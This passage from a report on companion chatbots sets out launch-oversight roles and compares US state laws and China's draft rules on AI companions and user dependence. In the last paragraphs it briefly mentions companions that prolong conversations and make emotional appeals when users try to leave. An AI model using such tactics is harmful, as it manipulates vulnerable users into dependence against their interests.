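A clinician responsible for safety should be able to stop any launch at once. A researcher whose bonus doesn't depend on retention should decide whether a version has passed the coping test. The chief executive may delay or drop a version that passed but may not launch one that failed. Only the board should be able to overrule the researcher, and it should do so in writing and set a date to review the decision. Nobody should be able to overrule the clinician to raise revenue.

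### What the law requires of companion chatbots

Hindustan Times reports that several American states have passed laws on AI in therapy, partly because they fear that users will become dangerously dependent. But most of the duties in such laws don't address dependence, so companies can't expect the law to settle how they should weigh graduation against keeping users.

| Place | Main duties | Does it ask for less dependence? |
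|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | Companions must tell users at the start, and every three hours of continued use, that they aren't human. Operators need a procedure for suicidal thoughts. | No |
| California, since January 2026 | Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI where people could be misled, and publish a procedure for suicidal thoughts. Known minors get a reminder every three hours to take a break. | Only through the break reminders |
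| Utah, since May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and may not use what people type to target advertising. | No |
| Illinois, since August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may use AI for limited tasks. | No |
| China, draft rules of December 2025 | Providers would have to warn about dependence, remind users after two hours, step in when someone becomes addicted and let people leave easily. | Yes, in part |

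An early version of California's bill would have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed this before the bill passed. The remaining warnings and crisis measures could save lives, but they have almost no effect on ordinary dependence. Owen's ten-minute sessions and Maureen's hour in the evening would never trigger a three-hour reminder, and neither would a companion that keeps someone talking for another 82 seconds.

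The Chinese draft is the only one of these texts that addresses dependence as a design issue. It would forbid providers from making it a goal of the product to replace social contact or create dependence. It would also require a companion to stop when the user asks to leave, which would rule out the appeals that De Freitas's team found. A company operating in China should check whether the final rules keep this wording. But neither the draft nor any of the American laws in the table requires a company to teach coping skills, reduce its help as people learn, or find out whether they can manage without the agent.
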